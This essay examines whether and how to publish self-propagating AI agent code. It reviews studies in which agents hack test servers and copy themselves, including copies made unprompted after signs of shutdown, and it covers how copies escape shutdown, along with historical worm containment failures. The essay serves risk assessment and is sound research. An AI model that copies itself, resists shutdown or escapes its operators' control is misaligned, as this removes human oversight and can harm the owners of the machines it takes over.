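# Norms for publicly releasing self-propagating autonomous agent code

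## What self-propagating agent code is, and why its release is a separate question

Self-propagating agent code is software that lets an AI agent launch working copies of itself on other machines or accounts without a person carrying out the steps. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built programs that spread by themselves in the late 1970s, to do useful work across a network. The new element is an AI model that can examine an unfamiliar machine and work out how to get software running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed models doing this from start to finish on deliberately vulnerable test servers.

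People who write such software have to decide whether, when, and in what form to publish it. Security researchers have published attack code for decades, and AI developers have published models for several years. Neither practice quite fits software that can keep copying itself after its user loses interest.

### Agents, frameworks and weights

An AI model is a program, usually trained on large amounts of data, that turns an input into an output. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. An agent is a model connected to tools so it can carry out many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples, and includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent.

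The tools come from an agent framework (also called a "harness" or "scaffold"), which is ordinary software that also gives the model memory and a loop in which to act. At the start of each loop, the framework sends the model the task and a record of everything so far. The model replies with an action, and the framework carries it out and adds the result to the record. Then the loop repeats. The same framework can usually work with many models.

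A model's weights are its learned parameters, a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Most leading companies keep their weights private and answer requests over the internet for a fee, so they can refuse a customer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that most models people call "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer has published the weights but neither the training code nor the data.

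### Worms and viruses

A worm is a program that spreads by putting copies of itself on other computers, and nobody has to open or run anything for this to happen. The usual distinction between worms and viruses comes from definitions that the computer scientist Eugene Spafford wrote in 1989 and restated in 2003 in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*. He defines a worm as a program that can run independently and pass a fully working version of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that adds itself to another program and stays inactive until someone runs that program. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise states in its glossary entry *virus* that a virus cannot run by itself.

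People often use these terms more loosely. Spafford complained that the press and many security companies called everything a virus, including the ILOVEYOU program of 2000, which needed a person to open it. Journalists also used "virus" for the Morris worm, which disrupted thousands of internet hosts in November 1988.

A conventional worm uses a fixed method to break into machines. WannaCry, which disrupted infrastructure in 150 countries in 2017, relied on a single vulnerability, and such a worm stops spreading once people have patched the vulnerability it uses. A Toronto research team built a prototype AI-driven worm in an isolated network, and its website, CleverHans, explains that patching a single vulnerability would not stop this kind of worm. The model examines each machine afresh and looks for whatever weakness it has.

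### Three routes to another machine

An agent can spread by exploiting a weakness in someone else's computer, taking control and installing itself there. Air and colleagues count three things that must be copied: the prompt (the text that tells the model what to do), the framework and the weights. For the largest model whose weights they moved, the weights alone came to about 119 gigabytes. Once installed, the copy needs nothing from outside, because the model runs on the victim's own hardware. But that hardware must include powerful graphics processors, which few servers on the open internet have. This limit may be temporary. In October 2026, CBS News reported a warning from Anthropic researchers that small models could copy themselves onto smart televisions and household appliances (*"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*).

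"Self-replication" is a loose term even here. Air and colleagues also tested Claude and GPT models, which could not copy themselves in full because their weights are stored on their developers' servers. Those agents instead installed an open-weight Qwen model on the new machine, so the model running there was different from the one that had done the work.

An agent can also buy or rent computing power, which takes no hacking. It opens an account with a hosting company, or uses one its owner already has, and starts a second instance there. The model weights don't have to be copied if the new instance sends its requests to the same commercial model as the old one. If the framework is a free public download, as it often is, the agent only has to copy the text that distinguishes it from other agents.

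The remaining route is to pass on instructions that other agents adopt, without installing anything. Text reaches someone else's agent, perhaps inside an email or a document, and that agent acts on it and sends it further. Air and colleagues point to a 2024 demonstration by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, in which a prompt spread this way between applications built on language models. Its inventors called it a worm, but by the older definitions it looks more like a virus, since the text does nothing until a host reads it, and the host's owner has already supplied the framework and the model. Air and colleagues treat it as a different threat from models that copy themselves, which seems right because the defence lies mostly in how agents handle text from strangers.

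### Agents made of a few text files

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 forum post, gives the fullest treatment of the rental route. It was prompted by OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that drew intense interest from late January 2026 and was soon, by the post's account, the most popular software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. One OpenClaw agent differs from another only in a handful of text files, which total about 50 kilobytes, or some 8,000 words. Everything else is available from the public project or from any of its forks, which are copies that other people control and can change. The author counted 51,000 forks.

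In the post's deliberately harmless example, Alice tells her agent to make a copy of itself on a rented server. While she sleeps, the agent uses her hosting account to create the server, fetches the framework, copies its text files over and starts the new instance. There are now two agents with the same personality and apparent goals. The steps would be no harder if Alice had stopped paying attention, or if the agent had been running scams.

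Safety researchers had worried mainly about models stealing their own weights, which is difficult because the files are huge and companies have begun to guard them. An agent that sends its requests to a commercial model doesn't need to steal weights, so the author expects this kind of spread to appear earlier, with less capable models, and to do less damage. The author predicts fraud, spam and wasted computing power, and compares the problem to computer viruses, which are very costly but don't threaten civilisation. Even that comparison is not very comforting, because the author cites Emotet, a family of malicious software that was spreading again within a year of police from eight countries seizing its servers in 2021.

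A further step in the argument is that an agent can edit the files that define it, so copies will differ, and the versions that persist and spread will become more common whether or not anyone designed them to. The author admits that success is far from certain, since many lineages die out.

The risk depends largely on whether anyone can shut the copies down. The post names several parties who could: the hosting company, the company that supplies the model, whoever handles the agent's money, and people who find security flaws in the framework. They should be effective against an agent that runs on an ordinary server and uses a commercial model, but much less so against one that runs an open-weight model on infrastructure no single company controls.

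Readers raised sensible doubts. One, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, found that it was passive and constantly asked permission, and noted that only expensive frontier models did the job well. Another thought that agents would fail the sign-up checks that hosting companies use to keep bots out. The author put the chance of serious harm from this source in 2026 below 20 per cent, chiefly because open-weight models were poor at long tasks, so a few companies could cut the agents off. That reason has weakened quickly. In tests that Air and colleagues published in May, a small open-weight model replicated itself as often as GPT-5.4 installed a copy of another model, though the targets were easy and nobody measured whether an agent could cover its own costs for weeks.

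Some readers also disliked the word "personality", since what runs is a whole system of code, memory and prompts. The author replied that neither the model nor most of the framework has to be copied, "only the handful of identity files". If so, the part that turns a general-purpose framework into a self-copying one may be a page or two of plain instructions, which a reviewer checking a release only for attack code would miss.

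### Four acts that go by the name of release

People use "release" for at least four different things:

- describing a capability, as when a paper reports that an agent copied itself, how often and under what conditions;
- publishing code that others can run, which may include the framework, the prompts and the test set-up;
- publishing weights, so that others can run the model without asking a provider;
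- setting a copy running outside a closed test.

The first shows readers that something is possible. Code saves the next person the work of building it, and weights let them run the model without relying on a company that could refuse to serve them. The last is not publication, although it is also called "release". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction in its glossary between releasing a model, which makes it available to others, and deploying a system, which puts it into use.

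Different people often perform these acts. In the Palisade Research project, which produced the paper by Air and colleagues, Alibaba had already published the weights of the Qwen models. The researchers added a description and their experimental code. They also ran copies, but on machines they had provided for the purpose, and they stopped the longest chain after three hops. Anyone who objects to the project should be able to say which of these acts was the mistake. Objections to Automaton, a project to build self-supporting agents, should be just as specific. *Personality Self-Replicators* objects to the Automaton creator's wish to let such agents loose, which is a more serious charge than publishing code.

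### What self-copying changes

The harm from an ordinary attack tool depends on how many people choose to use it and for how long. The harm from self-copying code depends less on either, since one user may be enough, even one who intends no harm. *Personality Self-Replicators* observes that every lineage of such code starts under somebody's control and can escape it because a person wanted it to, because a prompt had an effect its writer did not foresee, or because a fairly ordinary agent behaved in an unlikely way. The cause makes little difference to the people harmed.

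When a normal program misbehaves, the owner of the machine or account can switch it off. Air and colleagues describe agents that have left their original infrastructure as having "no single off switch", and as a growing population "that no one owns". Legal responsibility is also unclear. Bengio and colleagues call it an open question who should answer for an open-weight model that someone else has modified for harmful purposes, and the question is at least as hard for a copy made by another copy.

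An author also cannot take published code back. Hosting sites can remove a project or a model, and Bengio and colleagues think removal is a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. Later corrections don't change existing copies either. For example, if the author adds a kill switch, a built-in way to stop every running copy, it won't stop copies made from the earlier version.

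The best argument against treating such code as special is that most of its parts are already public. Frameworks and capable open-weight models are free, and one more repository may add little to what an attacker could already do. Security researchers call that addition the marginal uplift. It is the right thing to assess, and for some releases it will be almost nothing. Openness also lets more people study a system and find its flaws. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable by itself.

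In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, experts estimated the chance that at least one worm attack in 2026 would cause $10 billion or more in damage. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that the AI capability in question was widely available. The sample was small, and the evidence behind the estimates was thin. The experts also disagreed about which release policies would reduce the risk most.

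### Who decides, and in what order

The developer, whether one programmer or a company, has by far the most control over the code, but only before publication. Reviewers have the next most. They may be a colleague, an employer's safety team, a conference committee, or outside auditors with early access, and they can ask for changes but usually see only what the developer shows them. Code hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face act mostly after publication, by enforcing their terms of service. Regulators can set duties for all of these groups, but they must write rules for capabilities that are hard to predict.

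The author faces these choices in a rough order, because some close off others. To find out what the code can do, the author has to run it somewhere that copies cannot leave. The author can then weigh what publication would teach defenders against what it would give attackers, and check any claim that the program does good. A warning to the companies whose systems are at risk has to come before publication to be of much use. The author next chooses the form of release, which can range from a public repository to a paper without the working parts. The hosts' rules and the law come last in this order, but a prudent author will have read them before running anything.

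## Judging what the code can do before deciding

An author deciding whether to publish self-propagating code first needs to know how well it works. Air and colleagues distinguish an AI system's capability to copy itself if it tries from its propensity to try, and their experiments measure only capability. Capability matters more for a release decision because anyone who downloads the code can instruct it to spread.

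Five research teams have published measurements of AI self-replication since 2025, and their results differ widely. One team found that leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication. Another, about a year later, recorded success in 81% of attempts. Models improved a great deal in between, but the teams also set very different tasks, and much of the disagreement comes from how much of the work each team did for the agent in advance.

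### Copying to a machine the agent can already reach

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested self-copying that required no hacking. They defined self-replication as creating "a running, separated copy" with the same functions on a device the system "has access to". The agent had to log in, transfer its code and model weights, and start the model and then the agent software. A copy counted only if it answered requests and could keep running without the original.

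Pan and colleagues put 32 models into one framework and gave each ten attempts to copy itself, without telling it how. Eleven models copied themselves, the smallest of which had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The researchers report that success rose from 10% to 70% between models of 14 billion and 123 billion parameters. Size is only a rough guide, though, because Air and colleagues cite a 32-billion-parameter model from the same study that also reached 70%. General ability separated the models more clearly, as no system with an average score below about 39 on LiveBench, a public test of language models, copied itself.

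Pan and colleagues also tried harder versions. In some, the destination lacked software or disk space. In another, an agent working on an unrelated task came across signs that people meant to shut it down. Every version had successful runs, including some in which the agent copied itself without being asked. These unrequested copies are evidence about propensity, but a few successful runs show only that the behaviour is possible. The whole study also ran in containers (a light form of virtual machine) on one physical server, so no agent had to transfer a large model over a slow connection.

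*RepliBench*, a set of tests that Black, Stickland and colleagues published through the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, covers more of the problem, but one part at a time. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, test whether a model can obtain resources, get weights out of a developer's systems, set itself up on new computers and stay there for long periods. Five frontier models succeeded on many of the components and were improving rapidly, but Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat.

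Component scores like these are easy to misread. Air and colleagues report that one of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families by pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of passing at least once in ten. Success rates also multiply across steps, so an agent that completes each of four steps half the time would complete all four about one time in sixteen. In practice agents can often notice a failure and try again, so the true rate may be higher, and measuring it requires running the whole sequence.

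Pan and colleagues made the related complaint that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their models mainly on sub-tasks and judged the risk minimal, without describing their frameworks in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. The complaint is fair, but the Fudan result doesn't contradict *RepliBench*, because an agent that can install itself on an open machine may still be unable to get or keep one.

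### Breaking in and copying in one run

In tests by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, the agent also had to break into the server where it would place the copy. Each target server ran a web application with one easy weakness and no further layer of defence. The researchers used a single prompt to tell the agent to attack the server and set up a working copy there, and the framework approved every command automatically. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT agents copied a Qwen model rather than their own. The results below are for the first target.

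| Model | Working copies | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% of 36 | 6% of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 16% of 37 | 14% of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% of 36 | 73% of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% of 47 | 0% of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0% of 85 | 0% of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% of 36 | 15% of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |
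| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 13% of 31 | 13% of 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |

The rise from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart, in May 2025 and February 2026, is far too large to be noise. The tie at 33% between GPT-5.4 and the small open-weight Qwen3.6-27B is much less certain, because with 48 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the Qwen model is roughly 22% to 47%.

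Air and colleagues quote the rates that exclude refusals, which makes a big difference for some models. GPT-5.4, for example, refused in more than half its runs. Excluding refusals seems right for judging deliberate misuse, because a person who meets a refusal can try again. For judging accidents, the rate across all runs is probably more relevant.

The success rates in the table also depend on how the software was set up, so they don't rank the models by skill alone. The Claude and GPT models worked as single agents in a framework that Palisade had written, while the Qwen models ran in publicly available coding tools and handed the copying to a second agent. The largest Qwen model failed most often at that handover. It took full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the second agent found the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26%, and the overall success rate was 19%.

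The team then let copies attack further servers. Success fell from 19% at the first hop to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Multiplying these rates gives about one chance in a thousand of three successful hops in a row, if each copy has only one try. In these tests the researchers saved each successful copy and restarted from it. In a variant where the agents launched the next hop themselves, 2 of 32 runs succeeded with the largest Qwen model and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B.

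Palisade's most striking demonstration used rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. From a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread through all of them in 2 hours 41 minutes, with a different weakness to exploit on each machine. One completed chain shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. The researchers had also pointed each machine at the next target beforehand, so the copies did not have to find targets themselves.

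In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested the Toronto worm on an isolated network they had built of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and small internet-connected devices. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent into the network and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of the 33, or 61.8%. It produced about five generations of copies on average and seven at most. It ran on a small open-weight model, using the hardware it had captured.

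Guan and colleagues also state that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. But 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities found gives 73.8%. The error makes little difference, but the counts are better for comparing the worm with other systems.

In the Toronto test, the researchers had seeded the network with common, real weaknesses, so 61.8% is a share of machines they had made vulnerable and isn't a good estimate for an ordinary company's network. But the worm also exploited three vulnerabilities made public after the model's training data ended, by reading advisories as it ran. Its abilities therefore weren't limited to what the model had memorised, which a test on old vulnerabilities alone would not have shown.

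### Small models on cheap devices

Palisade's and Toronto's copies needed graphics processors that most household devices lack. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) ran several separate experiments to see whether cheaper hardware would be enough. This Anthropic research was the basis for the warning about televisions and household appliances that CBS News reported.

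In the first, a model with 9 billion parameters tried to get a language model running on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight. In another, the researchers themselves split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 400-token reply would take about 17 minutes, and an agent needs many replies to get anything done.

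The copying experiment used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, with a worm planted on one of them. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could complete many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

So no small model copied itself from one cheap device to another. The claim that this may be months away rests on a forecast that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Zhou and Freeman call that a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). They expect such a worm to spread slowly, doubling over a period of days, but to be hard to shut down.

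Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, was the sharpest critic. He wrote that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency. According to Nolan, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the prompts told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still fell short of the headline claim. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar objections. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

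Zhou and Freeman had already conceded several of the facts. In their post, they call the result an upper bound on real-world success because the login was missing. They also say that the emulated devices could not hold the model that controlled the copying, so they ran it on another server. The second point is more damaging, because a worm that depends on a server elsewhere can be stopped by shutting that server down, while they warn that there would be no such off switch.

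Kurtzer is right that the experiments don't demonstrate the headline claim and didn't test hacking. His complaint about the prompts matters less for a decision about publication, because anyone who obtains the released code can write the same prompt, and an author should assume that somebody will. The complaint would matter a lot if the claim were that models spontaneously turn into worms.

### Planted weaknesses and absent defenders

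Critics raised much the same objections to Palisade's work. The website Live in the Future noted that a competent administrator would have patched the targets, that the researchers told the agents to replicate, and that every target already had a suitable graphics processor. A rogue agent would have to find such machines for itself. Air and colleagues disclose all of this. They describe the weaknesses as low in difficulty and the targets as undefended, but argue that the work is relevant because the four classes of weakness they used turn up regularly in real software. The chain across rented machines also shows that copying can work outside a containerised laboratory, though not that an agent could find suitable targets.

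Later evidence has weakened the objection about planted flaws, at least for the strongest models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports results from a cyber range, a simulated company network on which testers measure attacks. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

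Thesis9 reported in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

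The test had limits. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The test also measured only whether models could break in, not whether they could then install a copy. Still, it weakens the objection that models in the replication studies got in only because researchers had planted weaknesses, since it showed that models can find weaknesses nobody planted.

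Tests on real software and hardware support the same conclusion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

The absence of defenders is a more serious gap, and nobody has fixed it. The AI Security Institute states that its ranges have lacked active defenders and defensive software, and that agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. This may matter especially for a worm, because each new copy gives someone another chance to notice it. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would help their worm hide, so their results don't show how it would fare against people trying to remove it.

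### Questions for an assessor

**Does the code work from end to end?** The answer depends on what counts as success. Palisade counted a copy as a success if it answered requests, even if it couldn't spread further. Whether the code spreads depends on the average number of working copies each copy makes. The population grows if that average is above one and dies out if it is below. The average depends on how many reachable machines are vulnerable as well as on the success rate per attempt, so a high success rate against one prepared target doesn't show that the code will spread. A test limited to one generation can also understate the risk. Nolan reports that in Anthropic's experiments, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, when small models left notes for their successors.

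People will run released code with newer models than the ones its author tested, so a finding that the code fails can soon be out of date. In Palisade's tests, GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, but GPT-5.4, released four months later, did so in a third of the runs it didn't refuse. Air and colleagues treat the strongest closed model's result as an estimate of the most that open-weight models will achieve as they catch up, which seems sensible for anyone assessing a release. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months, and its later measurements showed a narrower gap. It cautions that these measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the frontier's most recent jumps.

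The first copy of a worm can cost the attacker far more than later ones. Qwen3.6-27B needed one data-centre graphics processor, which whoever starts the chain must own or rent. Guan and colleagues argue that each further infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims supply the computing power. That is true of money, but spreading also takes time. A worm that takes days to double gives defenders a chance to respond that WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days, did not.

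An honest report would give results for machines with current patches and ordinary monitoring as well as for targets prepared for the test. Tests on prepared targets alone can show that the code copies itself, but they can't support a claim that it would be harmless outside the laboratory. If the code failed against a defended network, that would be more reassuring, though only for the models tested.

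**How much of the ability comes from the framework?** This question bears most directly on release because the framework is usually the new part that the author would make public. Guan and colleagues used a model small enough to run on one graphics processor, a kind that earlier researchers had dismissed as too weak for this work. They hypothesize that such models already reason well enough and mainly lack technical knowledge, which a good framework can supply "to a surprising degree". If they are right, testing the model without the framework would badly underestimate the finished system.

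Pan and colleagues' framework, by contrast, was a general one, not designed for dangerous tasks, yet 11 of their 32 systems copied themselves. The comparison isn't direct, since their agents didn't have to break in. An author can compare directly by running the same model on the same contained targets, once in an ordinary public framework and once in the new code. If the public framework does nearly as well, publication probably adds little to what people can already do. A large difference would mean that the new code needs the most care, even if every model it uses has been free to download for months.

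## Containing copies during tests, and how containment has failed

Self-copying code can escape as early as its first test run. Several people have lost control of such code, including some who had taken precautions. The limits that failed were usually built into each copy, such as a cap on how many machines to use, while those that held were mostly outside the copies.

### A worm on Xerox's own network

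The earliest well-documented failure happened in a permitted experiment. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, many of them idle at night. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe how they spread a single computation across the idle machines. Each part of the worm, called a segment, ran on one machine and stored the number of machines the whole worm should occupy. The segments regularly sent one another status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed, found another idle machine and copied the program there.

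The worm could not take over an Alto that somebody was using, because the machine would restart from the network only if it accepted the request. Shoch and Hupp also gave the worm no software for writing to a local disk, in case a user had left a disk in an idle machine. They never found a worm trying to write to one.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to exercise the copying mechanism. By morning, dozens of Altos had crashed. When someone restarted one, the worm loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted in transit between machines and could no longer start properly. Each new copy failed at once, leaving the worm one machine short, so it searched for another. The building was large, nobody knew which machines were still running a copy, and some machines were behind locked doors.

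The two researchers had worried that something like this might happen, so they had a separate control program that could send a message over the network ordering every running segment to stop, whatever else it was doing. They sent the message and the worm stopped, but about 100 machines around the building had crashed.

The size limit depended on every copy working as well as the original. The worm stayed at a fixed size by replacing missing segments, but when a copy was damaged, the same rule crashed one computer after another, even though no part of the program was written to do harm.

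Worms could also outgrow their limit without any corruption. If someone disconnected the equipment joining two halves of the network, each segment of a two-segment worm would treat the other as dead and start a replacement. Reconnecting the network then left two worms running. Shoch and Hupp added more error checks and wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a set size. After the early trials, their worms ran without trouble, one for over a month.

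The emergency stop worked under two favorable conditions that later worms did not meet: every copy was on a network that one employer controlled, and the copies still running could receive the stop message and act on it.

### Cohen's experiments and the loss of permission

No virus escaped during Fred Cohen's experiments, but the people in charge of the computers refused to allow any more. Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wrote a virus in November 1983 to demonstrate at a security seminar. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) reports that writing it took eight hours and that he got permission within a week to test it.

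He put the virus in a new program for displaying files and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. He carried out each infection by hand, encrypted the parts of the code, added traces so the virus could not spread unnoticed, and cleaned the infected files afterwards. In five trials he gained full rights over the system in under 30 minutes on average, and always in under an hour.

Once Cohen announced these results, the administrators banned all further security experiments on their system. The ban covered planned additions that could have helped detect viruses. He negotiated for months to run tests on other systems and offered to let staff observe and oversee everything, but was still refused. One security officer would not read the proposals.

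Cohen called this a fear reaction. He argued that such bans block only legitimate work, because trustworthy users won't launch attacks and malicious users will ignore the ban. That is a good argument against banning all tests, but the administrators had a better case than he acknowledged. He had run the first trials on a shared computer, and some of its users did not know about them. The administrators had consented on those users' behalf, and the speed of the takeover surprised even Cohen.

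A later test did go ahead in July 1984, when Cohen had a Univac 1108 to himself for two weeks, with a dedicated system disk, terminal, printer and accounts. The hosts had agreed in principle within hours, but the arrangements took months. After 26 hours of computer time, he showed about ten administrators, programmers and security officers a virus that could move from a lower security level to a higher one.

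Cohen's technical precautions were adequate, as far as anyone knows. His mistake was expecting a successful, harmless demonstration to make the next one easier to arrange. A researcher planning a series of tests would do better to decide at the start which results would end the series, and to keep other people's files out of the tests.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm without permission on the internet, then mainly a research network of about 60,000 computers, to demonstrate how poor its security was. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he had tried to limit the worm's effects. He wanted it to use little computing time. It also checked whether a machine already had a copy before copying itself there, and if it found one, it was supposed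 to leave the machine alone.

Morris then worried that other programmers would defeat the worm by setting their machines to answer falsely that they already had a copy. So he made the worm ignore that answer one time in seven and copy itself anyway.

The harm from this exception depended on how often the check ran. After seven checks a machine has one extra copy, and after 700 it has 100. Each extra copy also checked other machines, so checks became more frequent as the worm spread. Morris badly underestimated how many there would be. He also relied on shutdowns as a second limit, since they removed the worm and most computers were shut down every week or two. According to the court, this would have kept copies from accumulating if he had estimated the reinfection rate correctly. Instead, machines around the country slowed to a halt or crashed.

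Morris guessed a rate wrong, and a trial on a small closed network might have corrected the guess. But his goals also conflicted, because he wanted the worm to limit itself and also wanted no one else to be able to stop it. He weakened the limit to make the worm harder for others to stop, and then could not stop it himself.

Morris soon saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected, and he contacted a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 on the morning of 3 November, about ten hours after the worm appeared, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning with three steps for preventing further infection. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an account by Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis of MIT, reproduces the routing record of the copy sent to MIT. That copy waited almost two days at one relay and arrived at 5:59 on the morning of 5 November, some 50 hours after Sudduth sent it. By then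 most sites had removed the worm. Eichin and Rochlis give delays of 20 hours and 6 hours, which don't match the record they print.

Others had worked out what to do much sooner. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) dates the first countermeasures from Berkeley to about 5 a.m. on 3 November, less than 12 hours after the worm's discovery. But many sites had disconnected from the network for safety, which also slowed the spread of the instructions. Pascal Chesnais of MIT's Media Lab had seen this problem by 3:10 that morning and posted a notice that the lab would refuse outside mail until someone found a way of killing the worm and "telling everyone how to do it without using email".

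*Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, found that there had been no plan for such an emergency. People who detected the worm did not know whom to tell, and some sites received conflicting advice about fixes.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from an estimate at MIT that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 machines there. Journalists then applied that percentage to the whole internet. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess". Hoy and colleagues also cite a Harvard researcher who estimated between 1,000 and 3,000. Without a reliable total, nobody could have confirmed by counting that the last copy was gone.

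### Stuxnet and WannaCry

Stuxnet was a weapon, not a test, but its makers took unusual care to confine its effects. The makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, wanted to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. The damaging part of the worm ran only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. A copy on a USB drive was supposed to delete itself after infecting three computers, and the worm was programmed to stop spreading after a set date in June 2012.

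A small security company in Belarus found the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. By that September, the security firm Symantec estimated that it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Accounts differ on how it got out. The New York Times reported in 2012 that a programming error had let the worm onto an engineer's computer at the Natanz nuclear site, and that it spread when the engineer later connected the computer to the internet. Symantec's analysis of recovered samples traced infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran, so the worm may have spread from those organisations rather than from Natanz.

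On either account, having no internet connection did not seal off a sensitive site, because people carry computers and drives in and out of such places and contractors work for more than one client. Stuxnet's three-computer limit failed to contain the worm because it applied to each drive and did not cap the total number of copies. The check for the right controllers did work, and the great majority of infected computers suffered no physical damage.

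WannaCry's makers seem to have had no interest in containing it, but a researcher stopped its first version within hours. When the worm started on a new machine, it tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned, and it quit if it got an answer. On 12 May 2017, the day of the outbreak, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address and registered it for about $10, hoping to track infections. He learned only afterwards that this had triggered a kill switch. The purpose of the check is still uncertain, but a common guess is that the attackers wanted to detect analysts' test systems, where any address may appear to answer.

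The stop was very lucky, and it was incomplete. Files that WannaCry had already encrypted stayed encrypted, defenders had to keep the address online while others tried to knock it offline, and altered versions of the worm appeared within days. Xerox's stop message was a safeguard because its authors had built it for that purpose and controlled how it was sent. An author who says that released code has a kill switch should be able to show the same, and should expect somebody to remove it from a later version.

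### How much time there is to respond

If the number of copies doubles every *d* hours, one copy becomes *N* copies in *d* × log₂ *N* hours. Going from one copy to 1,000 takes just under ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

| Worm | Doubling time | From 1 copy to about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | about 6 hours |
| A worm that doubles every three days | 3 days | about a month |

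The first two doubling times were measured in the early stages of real outbreaks. The third is hypothetical but in line with what Zhou and Freeman expect of an AI worm on cheap household devices.

Slammer, whose author drew on published attack code, spread too fast for anyone to respond. Only a barrier that was already in place could have stopped it from reaching 1,000 machines. Code Red left a few hours to respond, which is enough if someone is awake and knows whom to call. If copies double every three days, their number roughly doubles over a long weekend with nobody on duty. That is a serious lapse, but people could still recover from it.

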